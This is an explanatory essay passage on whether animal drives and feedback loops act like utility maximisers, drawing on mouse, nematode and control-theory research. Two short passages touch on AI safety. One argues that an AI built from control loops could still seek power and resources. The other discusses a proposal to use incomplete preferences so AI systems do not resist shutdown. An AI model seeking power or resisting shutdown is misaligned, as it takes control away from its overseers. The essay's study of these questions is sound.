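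Halving both gains changes what the person does here, because the required lead stays the same, whereas halving both thermostats' gains left the heater's resting point in the sealed room at 20 degrees. The series also considers a proportional rule, which lets an option win only if the runner-up has at most 90% of its votes. Under that rule, 40 against 45 is already decisive, as is 20 against 22.5, and the explanation of anxiety no longer works. Slime Mold Time Mold says the rules of voting still have to be found by experiment.

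Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, agrees that people have innate drives of different strengths, but rejects much of the proposed mechanism. He points out that the best-studied hunger neurons respond to several hormones from the stomach, gut and fat cells, and affect pain tolerance and body heat as well as eating. This is feedback, but it has no clear setpoint or error signal. He also sees no need for a gate that selects one drive at a time. In his example, a slightly hungry person compares going out for a meal with staying in to watch television, and stays in because it takes less effort.

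In Byrnes's account, drives shape a single learned value that the brain uses to compare whole plans, rather than governors voting for actions directly. One of his examples is a person who doesn't drink now so as not to need the toilet later. If governors voted directly, the one for needing the toilet should be inactive, because it has no error yet. Byrnes adds that he may have misunderstood this part, and the example is weaker than it looks, since Slime Mold Time Mold's governors can vote against predicted errors. But the toilet governor would then need to predict the effects of a drink hours ahead, and every other governor would need similar knowledge of its own, a duplication that a single learned value avoids.

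In Byrnes's account, the brain computes something close to a utility that changes with hunger and mood, while in Slime Mold Time Mold's it compares only vote totals. In both, an organism takes whichever action has the highest score at that moment, so ordinary choices would hardly distinguish the two accounts.

They also disagree about artificial agents. Slime Mold Time Mold argues that AI systems built from governors would not seek power or resources as a means to their goals. Byrnes replies with the example of a man who learns that a criminal will try to murder his children in ten years. On this theory the man is also a bundle of governors, yet he would start to gather money, allies and influence. The example shows that building an agent from loops does not prevent it from seeking power or resources when one of the loops can plan far ahead.

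### Refusing to trade in either direction

An animal that continues whatever it was doing has what philosophers call a preferential gap between eating and drinking, which violates completeness. A small change in the options distinguishes this gap from indifference. If the animal were indifferent at a hunger of 5 and a thirst of 6, a slight increase in thirst should make it drink, but an eating animal still eats at a thirst of 6.5.

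The gap does not expose the animal to a money pump. While hunger and thirst stay fixed, each switch takes it to a need at least 2 units larger than the one it was serving, so no series of switches can return it to the need it started with. In the previous section, thresholds produced cycles in an agent that compared some pairs by temperature and others by humidity, but here every comparison uses the same scale.

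John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, made a general argument of this kind. Suppose someone prefers whichever of two pizza toppings they already have. They refuse to trade in either direction, so nobody can lead them through a cycle of trades, yet no utility function over toppings describes them. Wentworth showed that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of states, match those of a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The committee accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off. He proposed such committees as a model of markets and perhaps of human minds.

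A committee of hunger and thirst, which rejects any move that worsens either need, would be more rigid than an animal with a margin. It would reject a move that reduced thirst by 10 units but added a tenth of a unit to hunger. An animal with a margin may accept a loss on one need for a larger gain on the other. Its preferences are incomplete only where the gap between the needs is small.

### What a veto costs

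A colleague later changed Wentworth's mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he co-wrote, argues that the members of such a committee can all gain by giving up some of their vetoes in advance. Its example is two people sharing a pizza, but the argument also works for hunger and thirst. Suppose an animal can feed in any of three places, which would leave it with these needs at the end of a day.

| Place | Hunger | Thirst |
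|---|---|---|
| Poor marsh | 4 | 4 |
| Good marsh | 3 | 3 |
| Dry field | 1 | 6 |

The good marsh is better than the poor one for both needs. Neither marsh is better than the dry field for both, so one of the needs vetoes any move to or from the field. Suppose that on half the days the animal starts in the poor marsh and can move only to the dry field. On the other days it starts in the dry field and can move only to the good marsh. With the vetoes it never moves, and its average hunger is 2.5 and its average thirst 5. Without them it always moves, and the averages fall to 2 and 4.5. It still spends half its days in the dry field, but it spends the other half in the good marsh instead of the poor one.

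If the second kind of day is twice as common as the first, dropping both vetoes raises average hunger from 2 to 2.33. The animal can fix this by randomising. If it ignores hunger's veto only half the time, it spends as many days in the dry field as it did with both vetoes, and both averages fall. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that a system can always gain in this way if it prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. The only systems that can't gain are those that already act like utility maximisers.

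The argument needs several assumptions, some of which are stated in the original. The members must share beliefs about which offers will come, and each must care about averages, as my marsh example assumes. They must ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the contract. A hunger loop cannot make a contract, though evolution or an engineer might change the rule on its behalf.

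The most important assumption for the switching margin is that moving takes no time or effort. Suppose an animal has a third need, cold, at 7.5, alongside hunger at 5 and thirst at 6. With a margin of 2, an eating animal will go and warm itself, but a drinking animal will neither eat nor warm itself. An animal with this pattern of preferences could supposedly gain by completing them, but the obvious way to do that is to remove the margin, which brings back the dithering. Once the walk counts as part of each option, refusing to switch no longer implies a gap in the animal's preferences, because it may prefer eating here to walking 4 minutes for a drink.

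The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection, arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences need not choose badly, even when moving is free. The danger is that an animal might go from the good marsh to the dry field and then to the poor marsh, because it does not prefer to stay at either step. It would end up hungrier and thirstier than it began. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. The animal could still go to the dry field, but not on to the poor marsh. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which offers are coming and can reason back from the last of them, this policy never requires it to act against a preference.

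Thornley's policy doesn't by itself help on days with only one choice, as in the marsh example, but Sami Petersen's reply does. He traces the loss to two further assumptions, that the agent looks only one step ahead and that it keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An animal that compared whole plans would see that always moving beats never moving on both averages. It could reject never moving without deciding whether the dry field is better than a marsh. Wentworth has suggested that such ways of avoiding the loss depend on small examples in which most trades never occur. Petersen answers that his results hold for decision problems of any size, and that an agent with mistaken beliefs about future offers would lose because of its beliefs, not its preferences.

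Thornley and Petersen seem to be right that avoiding such losses doesn't require a utility function. But the agents they describe have foresight or memory, and a pair of loops with fixed vetoes has neither, so it would lose in the marshes. Evolution or an engineer could fix this by completing the pair's preferences or by enabling it to plan, and the argument for contracts does not show which would happen. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down. That safeguard might not last if such systems tended to complete their preferences.

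### Counting memory as part of the state

Path dependence disappears if the description of the state includes whatever the system remembers. Wentworth's example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Splitting New York into two states, one for each route, makes the preferences consistent. Humphrys similarly argues that a rule that depends only on the present state can make animals seem to tire of an activity and switch, if the state includes internal conditions such as hunger or dirtiness.

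For the animal with a margin of 2, the repair is to add the current activity to the state and give that activity a bonus of 2. At a hunger of 5 and a thirst of 6, an eating animal scores eating at 7 and drinking at 6, while a drinking animal scores them at 5 and 8. Each takes the option with the higher score, so each continues what it is doing. The robot's busy signal works the same way.

This repaired function still makes testable predictions. It predicts that an eating animal will switch to drinking when thirst exceeds hunger by 2, whether hunger is 5 or 15, whereas inhibition between drives predicts a switch at a constant ratio of thirst to hunger. But the function rules out less than one that depends on needs alone, because two animals with the same needs may now behave differently without contradicting it. Choices also cannot test part of the function. Nobody can offer an animal that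 has been eating the option of having been drinking, so its choices cannot show which past it would prefer.

Adding memory to the utility function makes it harder to test. If an animal's choice could depend on its last ten choices between food and water, there would be 1,024 possible histories for every combination of hunger and thirst. The 22 mouse sessions, with hundreds of choices each, could not cover all these cases. A function that may depend on the whole past can fit any behavior, just like the function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did.

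The mice appear to need much less memory than that. Richman and colleagues found no significant effect of earlier reward patterns on the length of later runs. But the last choice alone is not quite enough to predict the next one, because a mouse was more likely to switch after a longer wait between choices, even when its needs were balanced. The landscape model predicts this, since the brain's state can cross from one well to the other during the wait. The last choice is therefore only indirect evidence of that state, which recordings made before the odour measure more directly. A utility that depends on hunger, thirst and this measured state could still mispredict the next lick.

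## Gains that depend on the options present

A loop's gain can depend on other signals. In Marshall and colleagues' model of feeding and drinking, the motivations to eat and drink weaken each other, so an animal's response to its hunger depends partly on its thirst. If the signals for different options interact in this way, adding an option can change how an animal ranks the ones it already had, which would violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

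### Equal and unequal damping

Suppose options A, B and C produce signals of 10, 8 and 6, and an animal takes the option with the largest signal. The signal from C might inhibit the other two by subtracting from them or by dividing them.

| Effect of C's signal | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 6 | A |
| Subtracts 3 from A and B | 7 | 5 | 6 | A |
| Subtracts 3 from A only | 7 | 8 | 6 | B |
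| Adds to a total that divides every signal | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | A |
| Divides A only, by 1.5 | 6.7 | 8 | 6 | B |

The animal never chooses C, but in two of these cases C's presence changes the choice from A to B.

Neuroscientists call the fourth case divisive normalisation. In its usual form, each signal is divided by the sum of all the signals plus a constant, which is zero in the table. A and B have the same denominator, so their ratio stays at 10 to 8 however strong C is, and without noise C cannot reverse their ranking. But adding C shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.11 to 0.08. If the brain adds the same amount of noise to every signal after the division, the animal will confuse A and B more often, though it will still choose A more often than B. A change in the odds is therefore compatible with equal damping, but a reversal suggests that C damps one option more than the other.

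The same is true of loops whose demands add. The two thermostats with setpoints of 18 and 24 hold the sealed room at 20 degrees. If a humidity sensor halves both their gains, the room stays at 20. If it instead cuts only the gain of the thermostat set to 18, from 2 to 0.5, the room moves to 22. At any fixed humidity, temperature still has a potential function. But if humidity also varies, and its own loop doesn't depend on temperature, the cross-gains don't match and no potential function covers both variables.

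### Budget lines for a worm

The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and nobody has found a part of its nervous system that calculates the value of its options. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested whether its feeding nevertheless looks like utility maximisation, using a condition from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

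Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on each of two days. On Monday oranges cost $2 and apples $1, and she buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday oranges cost $1 and apples $2, and she buys 2 oranges and 3 apples. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only $7 on Monday, leaving her a dollar for another apple. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must therefore like Monday's bundle better. But Monday's bundle would also have cost $7 on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning she must like Tuesday's better. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both choices.

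GARP forbids this pattern and longer chains that lead to the same contradiction. If a person's choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that she likes bundle X at least as much as bundle Y, she must never buy Y when X costs less. A finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits all of the choices.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index to measure how serious the violations are. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same fraction when working out what the shopper could have afforded, until the contradictions disappear. In the example they disappear at $7, so the index is 7/8, or 0.875. A consistent shopper scores 1. Other researchers have used the index to study patients with frontal lobe damage and children of differing mathematical ability.

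To give worms a budget, Katzen and colleagues clamped each one by its middle in a microfluidic chip, at the border between two streams of bacteria. Worms grow quickly on the species in one stream and more slowly on the species in the other. The worm could swing its head freely between the two. Electrodes recorded each contraction, or pump, of the throat muscle the worm uses to swallow, and a camera recorded which stream its head was in.

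The experiment treats a worm's pumps as its budget, since a pump used in one stream of food can't be used in the other. If the bacteria in a stream are half as dense, the worm needs twice as many pumps to swallow the same number of cells. Worms differed greatly in how much they ate in 12 minutes, so the researchers measured the proportion of each worm's pumps used on each food. By changing the two densities, they made seven budget lines, each showing the combinations of the two foods a worm could eat with the same number of pumps. Some of these lines crossed. The researchers tested 203 worms, about half of which had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods.

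Neither the trained nor the untrained worms violated the axiom. Both groups preferred the better food when the two foods were equally dense, but used most of their feeding pumps on the other food when the better one was dilute enough.

However, a test with seven lines is easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms choosing at random would have passed it 87% of the time, but would pass the test with a standard set of 11 lines only 6% of the time. They used the measured responses to predict what worms would choose on the 11 lines, without testing worms on them, and the predicted choices passed at least 98% of the time.

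Each worm faced only one budget line, and the researchers applied the axiom to group averages. The result therefore shows that the worms' average behaviour is consistent across the seven budget lines, but not that any individual worm would be consistent if it faced all of them.

### Why the worms could hardly fail

Katzen and colleagues prove that worms will satisfy the axiom if the share of pumps they spend on a food never falls as that food becomes denser relative to the other. With two goods, any violation must include a pair of choices that contradict each other directly, as the shopper's did. Suppose two budget lines cross, and the better food is denser on the second. The worm's choices can contradict each other only if it eats less of the better food on the second line than on the first. But on the second line it spends at least as large a share of its pumps on that food, and each pump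 brings in more of it, so the worm must eat more.

GARP is a weak condition. A worm that ignored the bacteria and swung its head evenly from side to side would satisfy it, because it would spend half its pumps on each food at every price. Its choices would maximise the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, and the same function ranks the rates of Semicoupled senders on the internet. The real worms did respond to price, so they were not doing this, but GARP alone could not have distinguished them from such a worm.

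The fitted utility function adds less than it seems to. The researchers used a form that economists often apply to human consumers:

U = (β × hᵖ + (1 − β) × mᵖ)^(1/p),

where h and m are the amounts of the better and the other food. β is the weight on the better food, and p measures how readily one food substitutes for the other. At p = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and a worm would eat only whichever was the better bargain. The function fitted well, and training raised both β and p.

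A consumer who maximises this function divides its spending according to the rule

share on better food / share on other food = (β / (1 − β))ˢ × Rˢ⁻¹,

where s is 1 / (1 − p) and R is the price of the other food divided by the price of the better one. With β at 0.6 and p at 0.5, for example, the right-hand side is 2.25 × R. The worm spends 69% of its pumps on the better food when prices are equal, and 43% when the better food costs three times as much.

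This is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of R. Katzen and colleagues had already fitted the same kind of curve to the worms' shares, without mentioning utility. The two formulas are algebraically equivalent when the share rises with R, so if one fits the data well, the other almost certainly will too. The utility function is a valid summary of how the worms respond to price, but it isn't separate evidence that they represent utility.

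The worms' steering produces the curve. They pumped at almost the same rate in both foods, so the share depended on how long the head spent in each stream. They spent longer on the preferred side by bending further towards it. The researchers suggest that some sensory neurons end a bend early when the food gets worse, while others extend it when the food gets better. If the combined effect grows steadily with the difference between the streams, the share rises as the better food becomes more concentrated, and the worm satisfies the axiom without comparing bundles.

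### Three smells in a circle

Worms make inconsistent choices between odours. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish, with one option in two opposite quarters and another in the other two. A chemical paralysed each worm where it arrived. The 28 options were seven attractive chemicals at various doses and a plain buffer. The researchers tested all 378 pairs, which together cover 3,276 sets of three options.

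In more than 85% of pairs, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly when each was presented alone. Many pairs had few repeats, so only 351 of the triples could be classified with statistical confidence. Of these, 243 involved three different chemicals, and about 3% of the 243, or roughly seven, were full cycles. That percentage depends heavily on the chemicals and doses tested, so it does not estimate how often worms are inconsistent in the wild.

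The researchers then adjusted the doses to find a robust cycle. Worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce such a cycle even if each member ranks the options consistently, as long as members' rankings differ. To test for this, the researchers retested the minority of worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. As a group, these worms now preferred diacetyl, so fixed differences between worms do not explain the cycle. Each worm's ranking could still change from trial to trial, which is how critics explained Tversky's results.

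A test with a third option counts against that possibility too. When the only other option was buffer, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the buffer, about twice as many chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol. Only about 10% chose trimethylthiazole, and diacetyl's share of all the worms rose to more than half. If each worm drew a ranking at random and followed it, adding an option could not raise diacetyl's share. Equal damping with noise could raise the share of the less popular option, but could not make it the more popular one.

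Iwanir and colleagues traced the cycle to one odour's effect on the worms' response to another. They filled the dish with one odour by fixing a soaked filter paper under the lid. A weak background of diacetyl reduced the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole, and a moderate one turned it into repulsion. A background of trimethylthiazole did not change their attraction to diacetyl.

Recordings suggest that this happens in a pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which responded to both odours but more weakly to each when the other was in the background. The worms' behaviour changed only towards trimethylthiazole, probably because it also repels them through other neurons. Worms without working AWA neurons avoided it even with no diacetyl present. Suppose AWA contributes 5 units of attraction to either odour, and other neurons contribute 3 units of repulsion to trimethylthiazole. If each background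 halves AWA's contribution, diacetyl falls from 5 to 2.5 and remains attractive, while trimethylthiazole falls from 2 to −0.5. These numbers are only illustrative, and the dishes did not show the loss of attraction to diacetyl that they imply. But worms that lacked AWA's receptor for diacetyl stayed attracted to trimethylthiazole in a diacetyl background, which is good evidence that the interference passes through AWA.

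### Which third smells matter

Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, asked which third odours change a choice between two others. They used a second pair of sensory neurons, AWC. One AWC neuron senses butanone, the other senses pentanedione, and both sense benzaldehyde. The AWA pair senses pyrazine.

The worms' relative preference between two odours stayed about the same when a third odour acted on the neurons for both or for neither. The preference could weaken or reverse when the third odour acted on a neuron that sensed only the preferred one. For example, worms that had preferred benzaldehyde to pyrazine switched to pyrazine when butanone was added.

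Cohen and colleagues explain this with normalisation inside each neuron. In a simplified version of their model, each neuron divides its response to an odour by 1 plus the total strength of the odours it senses. An odour's value is the average response to it across the neurons that sense it. Suppose benzaldehyde has a strength of 3, and pyrazine and the third odour each have a strength of 2.

| Third odour | Benzaldehyde | Pyrazine | Third odour's own value |
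|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.67 | – |
| Butanone, sensed by one AWC neuron | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| An odour that all four neurons sense | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Butanone has the lowest value in its row, but it reduces benzaldehyde's value enough that pyrazine ranks first. The odour that all four neurons sense reduces the values of both benzaldehyde and pyrazine without changing their order.

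The model also fits results from mutant worms that have two butanone-sensing AWC neurons instead of one. In the example, butanone at a strength of 1 would reverse a mutant's choice (0.60 against 0.67) but not a normal worm's (0.68 against 0.67). The real mutants did reverse their preferences at lower concentrations than normal worms. Trimethylthiazole should be harder to displace than benzaldehyde, because all four neurons sense it and butanone interferes with only a quarter of its signal. In normal worms, butanone caused no consistent change in the preference for trimethylthiazole.

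Under the model, pentanedione should also have weakened the preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine, because it acts on benzaldehyde's other AWC neuron, but it didn't. To explain this result, Cohen and colleagues added the assumption that the worm relies mainly on the butanone-sensing neuron when it evaluates benzaldehyde. They then tested the model with isoamyl alcohol, which seemed to depend on the two AWC neurons about equally, so pentanedione should have weakened the preference for it over pyrazine. It did, though the effect was statistically significant only at the highest of five concentrations.

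The researchers also tested whether the reversal could help worms avoid danger, since benzaldehyde and butanone together might signal something harmful in the wild. But worms preferred a spot with both odours to a spot with benzaldehyde alone, so the reversal looks like a side effect of packing many odour receptors into a few neurons.

### Food that is harder to swallow

A worm can also make consistent choices between two foods without comparing them. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025), in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments. Worms pumped at the same rate when feeding on the filaments as on normal bacteria but stored less fat, which suggests they swallowed less food per pump. The treatment did not detectably change the bacteria's nutrient content or how strongly the bacteria attracted worms from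 a distance.

The researchers put normal bacteria at one end of a T-shaped maze and long bacteria at the other, and counted the worms at each end after an hour. A preference index of 1 means that all the worms were in the normal bacteria, and −1 means that all were in the long bacteria.

| Density of normal bacteria | Density of long bacteria | Preference index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
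| 1 | 2 | −0.17 |

The middle value was not statistically different from zero, so Millet and colleagues concluded that long bacteria are worth two-thirds as much to a worm as normal ones. An economic model in which effort reduces value by a fixed fraction predicts indifference whenever the densities are in a ratio of 2 to 3. They found no preference at densities of 2 and 3 or at 0.5 and 0.75, as the model predicts. These results give the model only modest support, because the index was only 0.10 even at equal densities, so a fraction somewhat above or below two-thirds might have fit them as well.

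Video of single worms on single patches suggested that the preference comes from how soon worms leave. They entered patches of normal and long bacteria at the same rate but left the long bacteria sooner. If worms enter two patches equally often, the numbers in them settle in inverse proportion to the leaving rates. An index of 0.10 means 55 worms on the normal bacteria for every 45 on the long bacteria, so a leaving rate 22% higher on the long bacteria would be enough to produce it.

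Suppose that the leaving rate depends only on the amount of food per pump, and that long bacteria provide a third less than the other bacteria at the same density. Leaving rates are then equal whenever the long bacteria are 1.5 times as dense as the others. The economic model's predictions would hold even if no worm compared the patches or calculated a discount. One of the referees for Millet and colleagues similarly argued that a threshold for leaving would explain the data more simply. The researchers replied that some standard tests of effort in rodents and humans also involve deciding whether to stay or leave. This is a fair defence of the comparison with other animals, but it also means that discounting in those tests may not require a comparison of values either.

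A leaving rule like this also protects against preference reversals caused by a third option. Each patch has its own leaving rate, so a third patch would draw worms from the other two without changing the ratio between them. This would fail if the smell of the third food changed how soon worms left one of the others.

### How the same animal can pass and fail

The food and odour results are compatible because Katzen and colleagues' test could not have detected the failures that the odour studies found. It used only two foods, so no third option could reverse a choice and no three preferences could form a cycle. The two foods may well damp each other's signals unequally, but both were present in every trial, so the measured curve would already include that damping. The damping would violate the axiom only if it made worms devote a smaller share of their pumps to a food when each pump delivered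 more of it. A stronger test would add a third food to the chip and measure whether it changed how worms divided their pumps between the first two.

The odour experiments offered a choice between one spot and another, so they could not show how a worm would trade some of one good for some of another. The search for cycles also covered hundreds of combinations, and Iwanir and colleagues chose their doses to make the cycle as clear as possible. Seven of the 243 triples formed cycles, so worms may still choose consistently between most pairs of foods.

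Experience might also matter. Worms in the chip could learn about a food's quality by eating it, whereas worms on the odour dishes followed smells that led to no food. Katzen's trained worms had also had a day to learn about both foods, but the untrained worms passed too, so training cannot be the main explanation. Nobody has tested whether a day of feeding would remove the odour cycle.

One referee of Katzen and colleagues' paper suggested that the worms might be following a single attractive odour that one food released more of, in which case they would not be trading off two goods. The researchers replied that, in their chemical analysis, the two food species gave off different mixtures, and the less preferred one released more of the known attractants. They added that worms eat unfamiliar food more slowly, which requires telling the two foods apart. The referee still thought the simpler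 account possible. Another referee objected that a shopper makes one decision, while a worm makes many small ones over 12 minutes. Katzen and colleagues replied that classical consumer theory also concerns rates of consumption over time, and that the axiom requires no assumption about how choices are made.

That last reply is correct, but it limits what satisfying the axiom can show. If choices satisfy it, at least one utility function fits them, and usually many do, but this does not show what the function is for. Katzen and colleagues considered whether the worms were maximising the total amount of food, the amount of the better food or their potential for growth. Under each of these goals, worms should spend nearly all their pumps in one stream at most prices, and they didn't.

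A failure reveals more about the mechanism, because it rules out any process that gives each option its own fixed score. One could restore a utility function by treating "benzaldehyde with butanone nearby" as a different option from benzaldehyde alone, much as adding memory to the state restored one for the hungry animal. Such a function remains testable under Cohen and colleagues' model, because only odours that share a neuron can interfere with each other.

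Showing that a worm represents utility would require finding a signal that tracks it. Katzen and colleagues looked for one in an AWC neuron while switching the worm between the two foods. The neuron's activity did not follow the fitted utility, the worms' preferences or any of 18 other economic quantities. It responded most when the two foods were equally dense. Eleven other pairs of sensory neurons also respond to food, and one of them, or some combination, might carry such a signal. But the researchers' proposed steering mechanism would work without one.

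## How loops rank gambles

The utility function fitted to the worms describes how they divide their feeding between two foods within reach. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function must also rank gambles.

Two systems can make the same choices between certain temperatures but different choices between gambles. Suppose both prefer temperatures closer to 20 degrees, but one penalises the size of the error and the other penalises its square. Given a choice between a certain 14 degrees and a coin toss between 10 and 20, the first system chooses the toss, because the average penalty is 5 rather than 6. The second chooses the certain 14 degrees, because the penalty is 36 rather than an average of 50.

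The standard remedy is to use gambles to measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

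A plain feedback loop does not respond to gambles over future outcomes. A thermostat heats a room that is at 14 degrees, but it does not respond to a coin toss that will decide tomorrow's temperature, because its sensor reads only the current temperature. A gamble can affect a loop only if something converts it into an error.

### Scoring a distribution

In an online discussion of control loops as a rival to utility, one participant asked how a controller would choose between two actions that might each create some lives and end others, with different probabilities. The reply was that engineers would have to add a way to represent probability distributions and a way to look ahead. A simulator would predict the distribution of outcomes under each plan, and the error would be the difference between that distribution and a target. The controller would keep its current plan until the simulator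 found a better one. But it would need a function to rank the distributions, and according to the reply, that function would in effect be the utility function.

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function scores each outcome separately and averages the scores, weighted by probability. A function that scores whole distributions need not work this way. For example, engineers sometimes design controllers to give a system's state a specified amount of spread, a problem that *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering* (2026) studies. A loop with a target average of 20 degrees and a target standard deviation of 2 would rank a coin toss between 18 and 22 above a sure 20. If 20 has the highest score of any outcome, averaging scores cannot produce that ranking, because the coin toss's average score cannot exceed the score for 20.

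### Averaging before comparing

The simplest way to make a loop act on a forecast is to give it the average forecast temperature in place of the present temperature. With a setpoint of 20 degrees, such a loop has no error when the forecast is an even chance of 10 or 30 degrees. The table compares this loop with one that minimises the expected squared error.

| Prospect | Average forecast | Squared error of the average | Average of the squared errors |
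|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 19 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| A sure 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| A sure 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 or 30, at even odds | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 or 19, at even odds | 14.5 | 30.25 | 50.5 |

The average-forecast loop prefers the toss between 10 and 30 to a sure 19, although it prefers 19 to 10 and 19 to 30. This violates a basic dominance principle, because both outcomes of the toss are worse, by the loop's own ranking, than the 19 it gave up. It also violates the independence axiom. Since the loop prefers 19 to 30, the axiom requires it to prefer a toss between 10 and 19 to a toss between 10 and 30, but it prefers the toss between 10 and 30.

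The two loops differ in when they average. The average-forecast loop averages the possible temperatures and then compares the result with the setpoint, so an error of +10 cancels an error of −10. The other loop compares each possible temperature with the setpoint, squares the errors and then averages the squares. This average equals the squared error of the average temperature plus the variance of the forecast. The average-forecast loop leaves out the variance, which is 100 for the toss between 10 and 30.

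A trader can exploit the mistake even though the loop's ranking of prospects has no cycle. Suppose the loop has a sure 19 and pays a penny to exchange it for the toss. After the coin lands, the forecast is either 10 or 30, and in both cases the loop pays another penny to return to 19. It then has the same sure 19 as before but has lost two pennies. A loop that forecast the whole series of trades would avoid this loss, because the average forecast after both trades is 19, no better than keeping what it had.

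People also violate independence. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many prefer the 33% chance of $2,500 to the 34% chance of $2,400. Some philosophers defend this pattern on the grounds that ending up with nothing may be worse for someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. That defence does not justify the loop's choice, because the loop takes a gamble whose every prize is worse than the alternative, which nobody in Allais's problem does.

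Animal experiments may miss the mistake that an average-forecast loop makes. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* reports a dominance test in which two monkeys chose between a safe amount of juice and a gamble with equal chances of two amounts. They chose the gamble when the safe amount equalled its smaller prize, and the safe amount when it equalled the larger prize. A system that compared only average amounts would also pass, because more juice was always better. A test for the loop's mistake needs a variable that can be too high as well as too low, with possible outcomes on both sides of the setpoint.

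### Why the noise often drops out

An average-forecast loop behaves perfectly well when it cannot affect the spread of outcomes. Suppose a room is e degrees below its setpoint, a controller adds u degrees of warmth, and a random disturbance with an average of zero and a variance of W then moves the temperature. If the penalty is the squared final error plus u², its average is

(e − u)² + u² + W.

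The best u is half of e, so the gain is 0.5 whatever W is. Noise makes the outcome worse but doesn't change the best action. This property is called certainty equivalence, because the controller can act as if the disturbance were certain to equal its average.

Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, explain why certainty equivalence holds for any number of steps in a linear system with a quadratic cost and additive noise. Multiplying out the future cost gives terms that combine the noise with the state or the control. These terms are proportional to the noise, so they average to zero. The only other noise term is the squared noise, which no action can change.

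Gains alone therefore cannot show an attitude to risk. In this room, a controller that minimises the expected penalty and one that applies the same penalty to the average forecast both have a gain of 0.5. Yet they would make opposite choices between a sure 19 and the toss between 10 and 30.

Certainty equivalence can fail for reasons unrelated to risk attitudes. If the heater's output adds noise with variance s² × u², the best gain in the example falls to 1 / (2 + s²), even for a controller that minimizes only the average penalty. Limits on actuators can also make the future penalty something other than a single quadratic function, and then the spread of the noise can affect the best action. Chuang and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the states in which ignoring the noise is still optimal. In their simulation of a building with radiant heating slabs, those states covered the whole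 operating range. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) studies sensors whose accuracy depends on the state, which can give a controller a reason to move to where it can measure better.

### Central banks and the average forecast

Central banks that target inflation run a large-scale version of the forecasting loop. They predict inflation under different interest rates and choose a rate that brings the forecast towards the target. *Price Stability as a Target for Monetary Policy* (Svensson, 1999) discusses which forecast they should use. They should use the mean if the model is linear, the uncertainty is additive and the loss is quadratic. They should use the median if the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and the mode, or most likely value, if every miss is equally bad, however small.

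Targeting the mean, median or mode of a forecast can call for opposite actions when the forecast is lopsided. Suppose the target is 2%, and inflation has a 40% chance of being 1%, a 30% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 5%. The mean is 2.5%, so a bank that targets the mean should tighten policy. The median is 2%, so a bank that targets it should do nothing. The mode is 1%, so a bank that targets it should loosen policy. The three banks have the same setpoint and beliefs, and differ only in how they penalise errors.

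At the time, the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank published the mode as their central forecast. Svensson calls the loss function that would justify this "relatively bizarre", though a bank can publish one summary and act on another. He also proposes that banks compare whole distributions when their policy choices affect the spread of outcomes. This would prevent a bank from choosing a policy with an even chance of 0% or 4% inflation over one that reliably gives 1.9%.

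### Gains that depend on the noise

Risk-sensitive control makes the gains depend on noise even when the actuator cannot affect it. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, gives the usual form. If L is the total quadratic cost of a course of behaviour, the controller minimises

(1/θ) × log E[exp(θL)],

where E is the average over the noise. For small θ, this is roughly the average cost plus θ/2 times its variance. A positive θ makes the controller risk-averse, a negative θ makes it risk-seeking, and as θ approaches zero the problem becomes the ordinary linear-quadratic regulator. Some papers use the opposite sign, including *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021), so a reported value means little without its formula.

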